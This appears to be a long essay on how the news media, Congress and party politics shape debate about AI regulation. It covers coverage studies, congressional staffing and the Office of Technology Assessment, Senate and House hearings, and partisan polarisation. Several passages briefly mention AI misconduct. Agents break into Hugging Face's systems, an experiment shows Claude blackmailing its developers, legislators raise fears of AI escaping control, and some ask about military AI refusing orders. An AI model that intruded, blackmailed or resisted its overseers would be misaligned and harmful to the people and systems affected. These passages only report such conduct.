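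This is strong evidence about one newspaper and one foreign conflict. Bennett expects a wider range of voices on issues that affect household finances, and less orderly coverage when officials are in disarray. He excludes elections because news organisations cover them differently. In the autumn of 2026, AI threatened people's jobs, the parties and their members disagreed about it, and a campaign was under way, so the theory makes no firm prediction about news coverage in those months.

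The theory also has some trouble explaining how the September debate began. Amodei published his essay two days before House leaders responded, so a chief executive raised the subject before officials took it up. The theory fits better if reporters treat the heads of frontier developers as they treat senior officials. This is a natural extension, since Bennett thinks reporters listen to people who are likely to influence the outcome. As long as Congress passes no law, the companies have more influence over the development of AI than most legislators do.

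Reporters can also uncover problems without waiting for anyone in power. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, credit investigative journalists with helping to expose the problems with COMPAS risk scores and the Dutch child benefit scandal. Bennett thinks reporters may reasonably privilege officials' views unless official debate leaves out a stable majority of the public. In that case, he thinks they should bring in opinion polls, opposition groups and independent experts. *When the Press Fails* adds that people who hear their private concerns discussed in the mainstream news "may begin to act as a public", though it accepts that open debate will not necessarily improve policy.

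### What news about AI contains

Researchers usually study coverage through content analysis, in which they ask the same questions about every article in a sample and count the answers. They can record how many articles appear, how favourable they are, or whom reporters quote.

In 2018 researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Rasmus Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen concluded that the coverage treated AI mainly as a private commercial concern and undercut the role of public action. People who see AI in the news as a series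 of product launches have little reason to think that legislatures have decisions to make about it.

Nielsen also cites Canadian research that found very few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic emphasis. Most of that work predates the growth in coverage that followed ChatGPT.

Vicsek and colleagues looked more closely at 208 articles from their three American newspapers. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, though the paper came out in 2026. Three graduate students coded each article for costs, benefits, sources and several other features. The researchers call the coverage cautious because grand promises were rare and reporters more often wrote that AI had failed to meet earlier expectations. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and the word "superintelligence" hardly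 appeared.

Benefits nevertheless outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, while costs outweighed benefits in 37%. These figures depend heavily on the *Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits outweighed costs in 58% of its articles, compared with 38% in the *Times* and 29% in the *Post*. If the three newspapers counted equally, benefits would outweigh costs in about 42% of articles and costs would outweigh benefits in about 40%, so the lead for benefits would almost disappear.

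The study's figures on sources help in understanding how legislatures affect the news. People connected with companies appeared in 155 articles, politicians or government officials in 35, and activists in only eight. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of articles that cited nobody with a stake. Costs dominated in 63% of articles that cited politicians or officials.

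Sources do not necessarily set the tone of a story, since its topic may affect both. A reporter covering a wrongful arrest will call different people from one covering a product launch. The figures are still compatible with indexing. If politicians are among the more critical voices in AI news, coverage will probably become less critical when they have nothing to say about AI.

*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) analysed coverage of generative AI in the *Times* and the *Journal*. The articles discussed societal and economic effects most often. When they assigned responsibility for creating or solving ethical problems, they named society more often than individuals. Readers of such coverage have more reason to look for a collective remedy than readers who are told to use chatbots carefully, though that remedy could be an industry standard rather than a law.

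*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares AI coverage by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The researchers used 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024, and 4,000 comparison articles on other subjects. Two language models judged the tone of each article and summarised its moral. The researchers estimate that an AI article had a 33% chance of being negative in North America and a 13–15% chance in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were more likely to be negative, at 41%. North American AI articles were also 15 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to have a cautionary moral, and this gap fell to 5 points when the researchers adjusted for tone.

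They conclude that the caution mostly reflects the general negativity of North American news rather than a special concern about AI. The comparison with other subjects supports this conclusion, but adjusting for tone probably goes too far. An article about a dangerous AI system may be negative because the system is dangerous, so the adjustment also removes some of the concern they want to measure. A positive tone is not a sign of healthy debate either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes research on Chinese state-aligned media that found national pride and optimism but almost no discussion of risk.

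To study which AI risks get covered, Allaham and colleagues collected 31,252 news articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify negative effects of AI, which it found in 12,385 articles (about 40%), and to sort those effects into seven categories. In the American articles, socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common (37%), followed by malicious use (31%). Safety failures and technical limitations, a category that includes dangerous capabilities, appeared in 20%.

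The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 37% of articles from left-wing outlets and 26% from right-wing ones. Right-wing outlets more often covered malicious use (43%, against 36% on the left) and, more surprisingly, discrimination and toxic content (36%, against 25%).

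Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots favoured leftists and that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The researchers classed all of these stories as being about discrimination, but a reader of one side's news might never hear the other side's complaint. On safety, left-wing outlets stressed how unreliable current systems were, while right-wing outlets stressed that AI might destroy humanity.

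Right-wing outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, which weakens these comparisons. The researchers also could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified across the six countries, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so their sample represents free online news better than it represents newspapers that people pay for.

### Why the findings differ

The British researchers found coverage that helped to promote AI, Vicsek and colleagues found cautious coverage, and Piper and Pearman found North American news unusually negative. Part of the difference is due to when the coverage was published. Vicsek and colleagues note that English-language coverage mostly stressed benefits before ChatGPT, and that some later studies found more emphasis on risks, although one still found mostly positive coverage. But the news articles they studied themselves also predate ChatGPT,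 so its release cannot explain the caution they found.

The choice of outlets also affects how optimistic coverage appears. In the same twelve months, the *Journal* was twice as likely as the *Post* to publish an article that focused mainly on AI's benefits. A sample made up mostly of business reporting will look optimistic in any year.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies code articles. Vicsek and colleagues call coverage cautious when it avoids extravagant promises, even if benefits dominate. Piper and Pearman include responsibility and regulation among cautionary morals, as well as harm, so an approving story about a safety law might count. Allaham and colleagues looked for harms. Suppose a newspaper reports that a hospital's AI system detects most tumours but misses rare ones, and that doctors should check its results. Applying their own rules correctly, Vicsek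 and colleagues could code the article as mainly positive, Piper and Pearman as cautionary, and Allaham and colleagues as a report of a harm.

Even the same researchers can get different rankings by changing the categories. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered 27 countries over the same period and ranked environmental risks last of six categories, just below existential risks. In the six-country study, environmental harms were part of the leading category in the United States because they were grouped with inequality and other economic harms. Politicians could cite these rankings to support opposite claims about how much the press covers AI's environmental effects.

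Using language models for coding also adds some uncertainty. The two models that Piper and Pearman used showed only low to moderate agreement on which moral keywords were most common, although human readers judged most of the keywords relevant. To separate the effects of date, outlet and coding, a study would have to apply one coding scheme to articles from many outlets, published before and after ChatGPT's release.

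### Coverage and the exchange of reasons

Counts of articles, tones, sources and risks do not measure debate. An article about September's events could seem balanced if it quoted both Sacks's warning that a slowdown would help China and Amodei's proposal to slow down. But readers would see an exchange of reasons only if the reporter also included Amodei's answer about China, and preferably Sacks's response to it.

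Coders could measure the quality of debate by recording whether an article gives a reason for each position and whether anyone replies to it. They would miss exchanges that run across several articles, such as a columnist's answer to an essay from the week before, so researchers would also have to follow particular arguments over time. They could then find good debate in negative coverage and poor debate in coverage with many sources.

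Vicsek and colleagues studied news articles published up to mid-2022. Piper and Pearman's sample ends in the autumn of 2024, as does that of Allaham and colleagues. All three samples are too early to show whether the Hugging Face attack led reporters to include more critics or more replies to critics. The House's September recess would be a good test of indexing, although the election campaign complicates it. If arguments about pacing faded from the news once members of Congress had gone home, reporters were probably depending on politicians to keep raising the subject. If the arguments continued, company executives may simply have taken the politicians' place, which would be worth checking.

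## How legislators learn about AI

Members of Congress follow the news, but they usually get more specific help before they question a witness or vote on an AI bill. Suppose a representative has to vote on whether to require outside evaluators to test frontier models. An aide who covers technology, probably along with several other subjects, reads the bill and writes a memo. For the memo, the aide may ask a congressional agency for a summary, call an academic, and meet lobbyists from companies and advocacy groups. If the representative sits on the committee that handles the bill, the committee's staff will also choose witnesses for a hearing and suggest questions. The facts behind the representative's questions may have come through three or four people, some with an interest in the answers.

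Many congressional aides start work on AI with very little guidance. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer (*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, June 2026) that staff keep coming to him because their boss wants to do something about AI and has given them no other direction.

### Personal and committee staff

By law, each House member's personal office can employ up to 18 permanent staff. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, found that the average office had about 15, roughly eight in Washington and seven in the member's district. These staff spend much of their time answering constituents. Committee staff can specialise in their committee's subject, so they usually know a policy better than anyone else in Congress, but the House now has far fewer of them than it used to.

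| Year | Committee staff | Staff in members' offices | Leadership staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,891 | 6,556 | 62 |
| 1992 | 2,233 | 6,932 | 106 |
| 1995 | 1,258 | 6,502 | 125 |
| 2010 | 1,508 | 7,213 | 228 |
| 2023 | 1,170 | 6,680 | 188 |

Most of the fall came in a single year, when committee staff dropped from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995, after Republicans won Congress on a promise to shrink it. Petersen counted names in House telephone directories and, for years before 2020, estimated the size of members' offices from a sample of 45, so small changes in the table mean little. But the loss of a third of committee staff is much too large to be an error in the directories. He suggests that the House may have moved from collective work, such as legislation and investigations, towards individual work, such as helping constituents. The Senate's total staff grew by 22% between 1987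 and 2022, according to *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023).

Surveys of congressional staff also suggest a shortage of expertise, which staff numbers do not measure. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional aides called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on surveys of nearly 800 staff in 2017 and 2019, describes them as overworked, underpaid and, because so many leave, short of policy experience. These surveys predate ChatGPT, and AI has since added to their workload.

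The Supreme Court gave Congress more reason to write the details of laws itself when it ended Chevron deference in 2024. Under that doctrine, judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so Congress could write a vague law and let the agency's experts work out the details. At a House hearing on how to respond, conservative and liberal experts all recommended more staff, according to a Roll Call report quoted by Claremont McKenna College. Few members want to campaign for this. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that voters often assume Congress already has too many staff.

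### The research and audit agencies

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members and their aides and writes background reports. In 2019 it had 543 employees to cover all subjects, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. CRS can respond quickly, but the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* quotes a former CRS researcher who spent more and more time helping aides with constituents' requests and felt unable to write frankly about the government's problems. The fact sheet also says that CRS withdrew a 2012 report on tax cuts under pressure from Senate Republicans. The Center campaigns for a separate technology office, so it has a reason to emphasise these weaknesses, but the 2012 case suggests that nonpartisan researchers can face political pressure over unwelcome findings.

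The Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly audits federal programmes. It is much larger than CRS, with 3,250 employees in 2019. That year it set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. The team writes long assessments of new technologies and short explainers, and it advises committees directly. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices, GAO consults groups of outside experts and has both its staff and outsiders review its drafts.

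In September 2025 the team published a two-page explainer on AI agents, ten months before agents broke into Hugging Face. An aide could read it in a few minutes and learn what an agent was. To judge whether a particular testing rule would have caught the agents' behaviour in time, the aide would need much more than two pages, as well as information that OpenAI held.

### Outside fellows and lobbyists

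Technology companies pay far more than Congress can, so outside organisations lend Congress people who understand AI. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's think tank trains conservative aides because he thinks Republicans are especially short of technical talent. Some critics say these programmes have too many links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do more good than harm, particularly if the fellows stay in government, but he asks why Congress borrows experts it could hire.

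Companies also send their own experts. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. These figures include lobbying on issues other than AI and exclude the industry's spending on election campaigns. A lobbyist can mislead an aide without saying anything false. They might correctly say that a testing rule would cost a developer $10 million a year, but leave out that the developer already spends $9 million on the same tests. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many people who understand chips but also makes money from the sales that Congress wants to restrict. Kosar says legislators need a broker who can help them "understand what they're not being told".

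### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress used to have its own agency for advice on technology. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often got their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money on it. Congress had the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for nuclear technology, but no comparable source for most other subjects. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Representative Charles Mosher, who told the House that year that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by experts in the executive branch. Most AI experts now work for companies rather than the executive branch.

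A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began when a committee chair asked for one. Chairs could act for themselves, for the committee's senior minority member or for a majority of its members. OTA's board, which had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, could also start a study. So could OTA's director, after consulting the board. Other members of Congress could not start studies. OTA received more requests than it could handle, so its staff consulted other interested committees, and the board then chose which proposals to approve.

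For each major study, staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled an advisory panel of experts and stakeholders. A panel on nuclear power included the president of a reactor company, a state utility regulator, a radiation-protection official and an investment banker. According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, a panel met two or three times, suggested alternative approaches and criticised drafts, but OTA did not ask its members to agree. OTA could therefore describe disputes that a committee required to reach consensus might have left out. Contractors supplied case studies and data analysis, and OTA staff took responsibility for the conclusions.

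The reports set out possible policies and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that members of Congress often do not want to be told what to do and would rather have a trustworthy account of the pros and cons of each option. A board split equally between the parties would also have struggled to defend a recommendation that one party opposed. A similar study of frontier AI might compare voluntary testing, compulsory outside evaluation and government licences, estimating what each would cost and which failures it would catch. Congress would then decide how much risk to accept and at what cost.

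Even with this approach, the reports reflected values. Richard Sclove argued in a paper for the Wilson Center that OTA sometimes gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because anyone who designs such a study has to make value judgements. For example, if the study of frontier AI left out a ban on superintelligence, a reader might conclude that no serious person supported one.

Even a purely technical finding could look partisan. In the 1980s OTA published an assessment of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and doubted that the shield would work. In a paper, the conservative Heritage Foundation accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the assessment. They commended it and advised him not to withdraw it,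 but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. In the same paper, Heritage praised OTA's independence and found its quality control as careful as that of its sister agencies, but still called for Congress to review OTA's procedures and possible biases thoroughly.

### Why Congress closed it

After Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, their leaders set out to shrink government, including Congress itself. Representative Ron Packard chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which was about $22 million. He told colleagues that OTA had "good, solid professionals" but that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could do the same work. Congress ended OTA's funding in 1995.

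Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who sat on OTA's board, disagreed. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports his comparison of the two agencies' staff, in which 58% of OTA's had doctorates in science or engineering and only 4% of GAO's had a doctorate in any field. Later events support Grassley. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002, and Congress soon stopped making extra use of the National Academies, the scientific bodies that Packard had named as another substitute. The seven-year gap after OTA closed suggests that these organisations had not already been doing its work.

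Other complaints had more substance. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said OTA's reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Participants in a 2018 workshop recalled that some reports took 18 months or more. OTA also worked mainly for committee chairs and its own board, so most members had little reason to defend it. Many Republicans believed it was biased towards liberal policies.

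These complaints help explain why OTA was vulnerable, but closing it saved little money. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote at the time that the office was small and "got lost in the dust" of the rush to cut Congress down. That seems the best explanation for the timing. Republican leaders needed to show that Congress was making sacrifices too, and they could abolish OTA, a whole agency, without angering many voters.

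### Reviving it or strengthening the existing agencies

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. Supporters want staff who work only on technology, under a board that both parties control. The science team at the Government Accountability Office also audits federal programmes, and the National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question for Congress in 2019, heard strong concerns that technology assessments might not get enough time and attention as a result.

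GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, said the agency could already meet "almost any congressional S&T need". It published nearly 40 technology assessments between 2019 and September 2025. The Academy's study recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small office to help Congress use their advice. According to the American Institute of Physics, aides told the Academy they wanted a standing roster of experts to call. The Brennan Center has proposed that GAO host a hub for this purpose.

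The Academy's recommendation is weaker evidence against OTA than it looks, because the Academy assumed that Congress had already chosen GAO and did not evaluate reviving OTA. Panel member Michael McCord said he would not call a revival a terrible idea but doubted that an office would last if Congress had declined to fund it for 25 years.

Funding is a problem for GAO as well. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, to approve a bill that would cut GAO's budget by a quarter, to $611.9 million, Roll Call reported. The committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) records that members had voted 33 to 27 against an amendment to increase the agency's funding. The committee's Democrats claim in *Legislative Branch* that the bill would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. The dispute is mainly about oversight of President Trump's spending, since the bill would also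 stop GAO from suing over money that a president withholds. But the cuts could also affect GAO's science team.

A committee's bill often changes before it becomes law. In 2025 House Republicans proposed to cut GAO's budget by 49%, and the agency's head warned that he would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and reduce investment in science and technology. If $611.9 million is a 25% cut, GAO had about $816 million for fiscal year 2026, so the 49% cut cannot have become law. Democrats, who opposed the 2026 cut, take over both chambers in January 2027.

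Congressional support for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment has declined. In 2019 the House voted to give the office $6 million, but the final law did not include the money. Representative Mark Takano's bill to revive and rename the office had 51 co-sponsors in that Congress, including one Republican, then 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million, and late that year the bill's sponsors said they would reintroduce it. Thom Tillis, its Republican sponsor in the Senate, did not intend to sponsor it again. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* notes that conservatives in particular still doubt whether the old model suits Congress.

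The $6 million they requested might pay for a few dozen people, who would still need expert panels and contractors. Transformer puts OTA's final budget at $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves, Hammond's colleague, thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. GAO already has a larger team than $6 million would fund, so the most practical course in the short term is probably to protect that team's budget and let more of its staff work only on technology.

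Under either plan, better advice could improve a bill that members intend to pass, but it would not give them a reason to pass one. The Center for Study of Responsive Law argues that with a functioning OTA, senators would have asked better questions at the 2018 hearings on Facebook and passed laws to fix what they found. Better questions are plausible, but it is doubtful that laws would have followed. John Thune, who chaired one of the committees, said that year that Congress no longer needed to ask whether to pass a privacy law, only what shape it should take, yet Congress still has not passed a comprehensive one. It also did little with its own task force's report on AI.

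### Britain and Germany

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, mainly writes short briefings for members of both houses. Germany's equivalent, which the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs for the Bundestag, writes longer studies on subjects a parliamentary committee selects. It published one on generative AI within about six months of ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer, so a parliamentary technology office need not be as slow as the US Office of Technology Assessment often was.

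Congress has a different job from either country's parliament. Kosar points out that civil servants develop more of the policy in a parliamentary system, while Congress has to write its own laws. Britain's best-known source of AI expertise, the AI Security Institute, is part of the government, which exempted it from normal civil service pay limits so that it could compete for staff. A British-style briefing service would therefore help Congress less than it helps Parliament, unless Congress could also draw on experts in the executive branch.

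### Who testifies, and what they assume

The public sees little of this private advice, but it can watch most committee hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the understandings of AI that witnesses and senators shared at six hearings. The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held these hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, and they produced 15 hours of testimony. Leach listed each witness's affiliation and the interest they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes.

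Leach writes that the technology industry supplied "ten of sixteen" participants, but elsewhere she gives the number of witnesses as 21, and her appendix names 21. It lists them as follows:

| How the appendix describes the witness | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
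| Media companies and their trade groups | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Current industry witnesses therefore made up 11 of the 21, or about half. Adding the two witnesses with past industry ties brings the total to 13, or 62%, almost the same share as ten of sixteen. But one of those two was William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, who testified at a hearing for insiders' perspectives, and a former employee may be a company's sharpest critic. The three people with a second field include Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a letter calling for a pause on the most powerful models. The industry had more witnesses than any other group, but Leach exaggerates in saying that participants "overwhelmingly" represented it.

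Leach finds three assumptions that industry witnesses often expressed and senators accepted. One is that AI will bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not do so. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. This is some of Leach's best evidence, because it shows a senator treating a company's hope as something closer to fact.

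Another assumption is that AI's development is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said he did not think a pause would happen. Leach argues that people who believe this will see little point in laws that would slow or redirect the technology.

Leach calls the remaining assumption "AI nationalism," the belief that American companies must lead because their technology carries American values. Rijul Gupta, the head of Deep Media, warned senators against China's state-driven approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and he wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

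Leach thinks the senators took these ideas from the industry, but the order of the hearings does not always support this. Booker spoke about the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third. Coons also made his remarks at the first hearing, before Gupta testified at the fifth. The senators could have heard the same ideas from other industry sources, or shared an American view of technology and of China. The study shows more clearly that senators and companies agreed than that companies influenced senators.

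It also does not report how often each assumption appeared or was challenged. Leach was looking for ideas that reflected faith in technological progress or the industry's view of the public interest, so she was less likely to record dissent. According to the Brennan Center, Senator Josh Hawley warned at the first hearing that AI might be immensely destructive and compared it to the atomic bomb. Altman said at the same hearing that the technology could do significant harm to the world, and news reports said he had asked for an agency to regulate it.

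She is open about her critical standpoint. She describes AI models as machines that copy and predict without learning anything, and concludes that companies' promises are mostly hype. That description is harder to accept now that hundreds of agents have worked together to break into another company's systems. Her strongest criticism, that the senators rarely asked for evidence of the benefits or asked who would receive them, does not depend on it.

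### When members raise the dangers

In June 2025, at a House committee hearing on competition with China, members of both parties brought up severe risks from AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems and whether a country could mistakenly create an independent AI that everybody would have to deal with. Among the Republicans, Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that automates AI research, and Neal Dunn mentioned an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed its developers. Ro Khanna raised outside verification of safety standards, and Raja Krishnamoorthi said no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe.

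These questions are evidence against the idea that legislators simply repeat what companies want to hear. Members treated competition with China as one source of danger, and Seth Moulton proposed an international agreement on the most extreme uses. But the remarks come from a newsletter's selection of the most striking ones, so they may not be typical of the hearing. A fair comparison with 2023 would require coding the full transcripts of both sets of hearings in the same way.

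The members also relied on outsiders for information. Tokuda based her question on testimony from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network. Anthropic has published research on blackmail by AI models, including its own. Companies therefore tell Congress about AI's dangers as well as its benefits, and Congress needs independent experts to check both.

A House Oversight subcommittee held a less formal discussion with company executives and academics in April 2026. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), members' concerns included government workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, sexual images made without consent, and military systems that might refuse an order on moral grounds. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert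 Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill everyone, but that the government should seriously fund safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

That exchange was direct, but the subjects were so varied that members could not have examined many of them closely. Another member, Eric Burlison, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, understood the dangers well enough to worry about them but said he had no faith that Congress would put common-sense rules in place. Similarly, in June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws in the same week that members questioned Beall.

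### Closed sessions

Some of the most prominent discussions have taken place in private. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held forums on AI where senators met company heads, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates without the press or public present. Geoffrey Hinton also gave a closed briefing in September 2026.

A private meeting can make people more candid. The 2018 Facebook hearings are remembered largely for how little some senators knew, and a senator who fears being mocked for ignorance may not ask a basic question on camera. In private, an executive can describe a security flaw the company has not yet fixed, and a researcher can give a rough estimate of a risk without seeing it in a headline the next day.

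But the public cannot judge the reasons given in a private briefing. If a senator comes out of one and announces that a pause is necessary, or that the danger is exaggerated, voters cannot tell whether the evidence was good or whether anyone in the room disputed it. Reporters have to rely on what participants choose to repeat, which makes coverage even more dependent on officials than Bennett's indexing theory predicts. Privacy may also help a company make claims that its critics would challenge.

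How much secrecy is reasonable depends on what the speaker will say. Hinton has been warning the public about AI for years, so he could make most of his case at an open hearing, where someone who disagreed could answer him. An unfixed security flaw is a better reason for a closed hearing. Once the company has fixed the flaw, the committee could publish the transcript and call the witnesses back to defend their testimony in public.

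## How party conflict affects debate about AI

At the House hearing on China in June 2025, Democrats and Republicans raised much the same dangers. A year later NOTUS, a Washington news organisation, classified most Republicans in Congress as supporters of AI and most Democrats as critics. Don Beyer, a Democrat who sat on the House's AI task force in 2024, remembered "a real bipartisan push to do something". Another Democrat, Seth Magaziner, said much of this bipartisanship had since "ground to a halt". Members had heard far more about AI by then than in 2024, so a lack of information cannot fully explain why their views diverged.

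### How an issue becomes partisan

Most political issues interest only specialists and the people they directly affect. Occasionally one becomes so contentious, for so long, that it changes what the parties stand for. *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) describes how this happens. Politicians first take visibly different positions. Voters notice the difference, and some start to like or dislike the parties because of it. Eventually party loyalties come to match opinions on the issue, partly because some voters switch sides but mostly because new voters replace old ones.

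Racial desegregation is an example of voters being slow to notice a change in the parties' positions. Votes in Congress between 1945 and 1980 show that Republicans were at first the more liberal party on race, at a time when many Democrats were southerners. Democrats began to move after the 1958 elections and were clearly the more liberal party by the later 1960s. In 1960 a national survey asked which party was more likely to see that black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. About 23% said the Democrats, 21% said the Republicans, and 56% saw no difference. Voters began to tell the parties apart only around 1964, and from then on their views on race also predicted which party they liked.

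The timing supports the claim that politicians move first, but it does not show that they started the change on their own, because the civil rights movement was pressuring both politicians and voters. Carmines and Stimson decline to say whether leaders or the public matter more, and they think many sudden public reactions fade. Some other issues probably started with the public, such as those that religious conservatives brought into politics.

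Members of both parties describe President Donald Trump as influential in the debate about AI. Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress". Vince Fong, a Republican, called Trump the strongest voice on why America needs to lead in AI. They disagree about whether Trump's influence is good, but both accounts are consistent with a party adopting its leader's position.

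### Why a party withholds its support

Parties also have a reason to look for differences. Lee (2016), in *Insecure Majorities*, argues that members of Congress fight harder along party lines when either party could win the next election. Democrats controlled both chambers for nearly all of 1933 to 1981, so Republicans had little hope of a majority and less reason to attack the Democrats' image. Control has changed often since 1980, and the Senate majority had switched seven times by 2016. A minority party that expects to win soon needs to give voters a reason to prefer it, and helping the majority pass a popular law weakens its case.

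Suppose a Republican majority proposes that outside evaluators test frontier models, and a Democrat thinks the bill is a small improvement. If she votes for it, the country gets a slightly better rule and Republicans get credit for acting. If she opposes it, she can keep saying that Republicans have done nothing, and her party may be able to write a stronger law after the election. Opposing the bill looks better the more likely her party is to win. Democrats were in roughly this position in September 2026, and they went on to win.

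Lee's theory is hard to confirm, because a Democrat might oppose the same bill because she thought it too weak. Lee accepts that the standard measures of ideology cannot separate these motives, since they record only how members vote. Her evidence is mostly indirect. Members and their staff admit to staging "message votes" to put opponents on record with an unpopular position, without expecting to change policy. States where the parties compete more closely also have more polarised legislatures. And since 1980 both parties in Congress have built up large communications staffs. As their influence has grown, staff who know about policy have lost some of theirs, which worsens the shortage of expertise that followed the cuts to committee staff.

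She allows an exception for proposals so popular that the minority would rather avoid a fight. Some AI rules might be that popular. But on the podcast Democracy Works she said that the general incentive would weaken only if one party gained a firm grip on power, and she saw no sign of that. The 2026 election gave no sign of it either. According to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters found the Democratic Party not much more popular than the Republican Party, even though Democrats won.

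### When party outweighs argument

A party cue is a signal from party leaders that citizens use to form an opinion without studying the issue. Using one is often sensible. Someone who has agreed with a party about taxes and schools for twenty years may reasonably trust its judgement on the licensing of AI models. The drawback for debate is that a good argument from the other side may then have little effect.

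Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus tested when this happens in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). They asked Americans about expanding offshore oil and gas drilling and about the DREAM Act, which would have given some young immigrants a path to legal status. Everyone outside the control group read arguments on both sides. The researchers had already tested how strong other people found each argument, so they could set a strong one against a weak one.

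They also varied what participants read about the parties. Some read nothing about them. Others read, for example, that Republicans tended to favour drilling and Democrats to oppose it, but that the parties were not very far apart and each had members on both sides. The rest read that the parties took those positions but were very far apart, and that most members of each party agreed with one another.

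When participants read that the parties disagreed mildly, they generally moved towards the stronger argument, even if their own party opposed it. When they read that the parties were polarised, they followed their party even if it had the weaker argument. They also became more confident in their opinions, although they had relied less on the arguments.

The way reporters describe a dispute over AI can affect how readers judge it. A Republican might read an article containing Amodei's case for a slower pace and Speaker Johnson's reply that America would lose its lead over China. She is more likely to weigh the two arguments if the article mentions that Republicans disagree with one another about AI. If it instead describes the dispute as Democrats against Trump, she is more likely to side with Johnson, regardless of how good his reply is.

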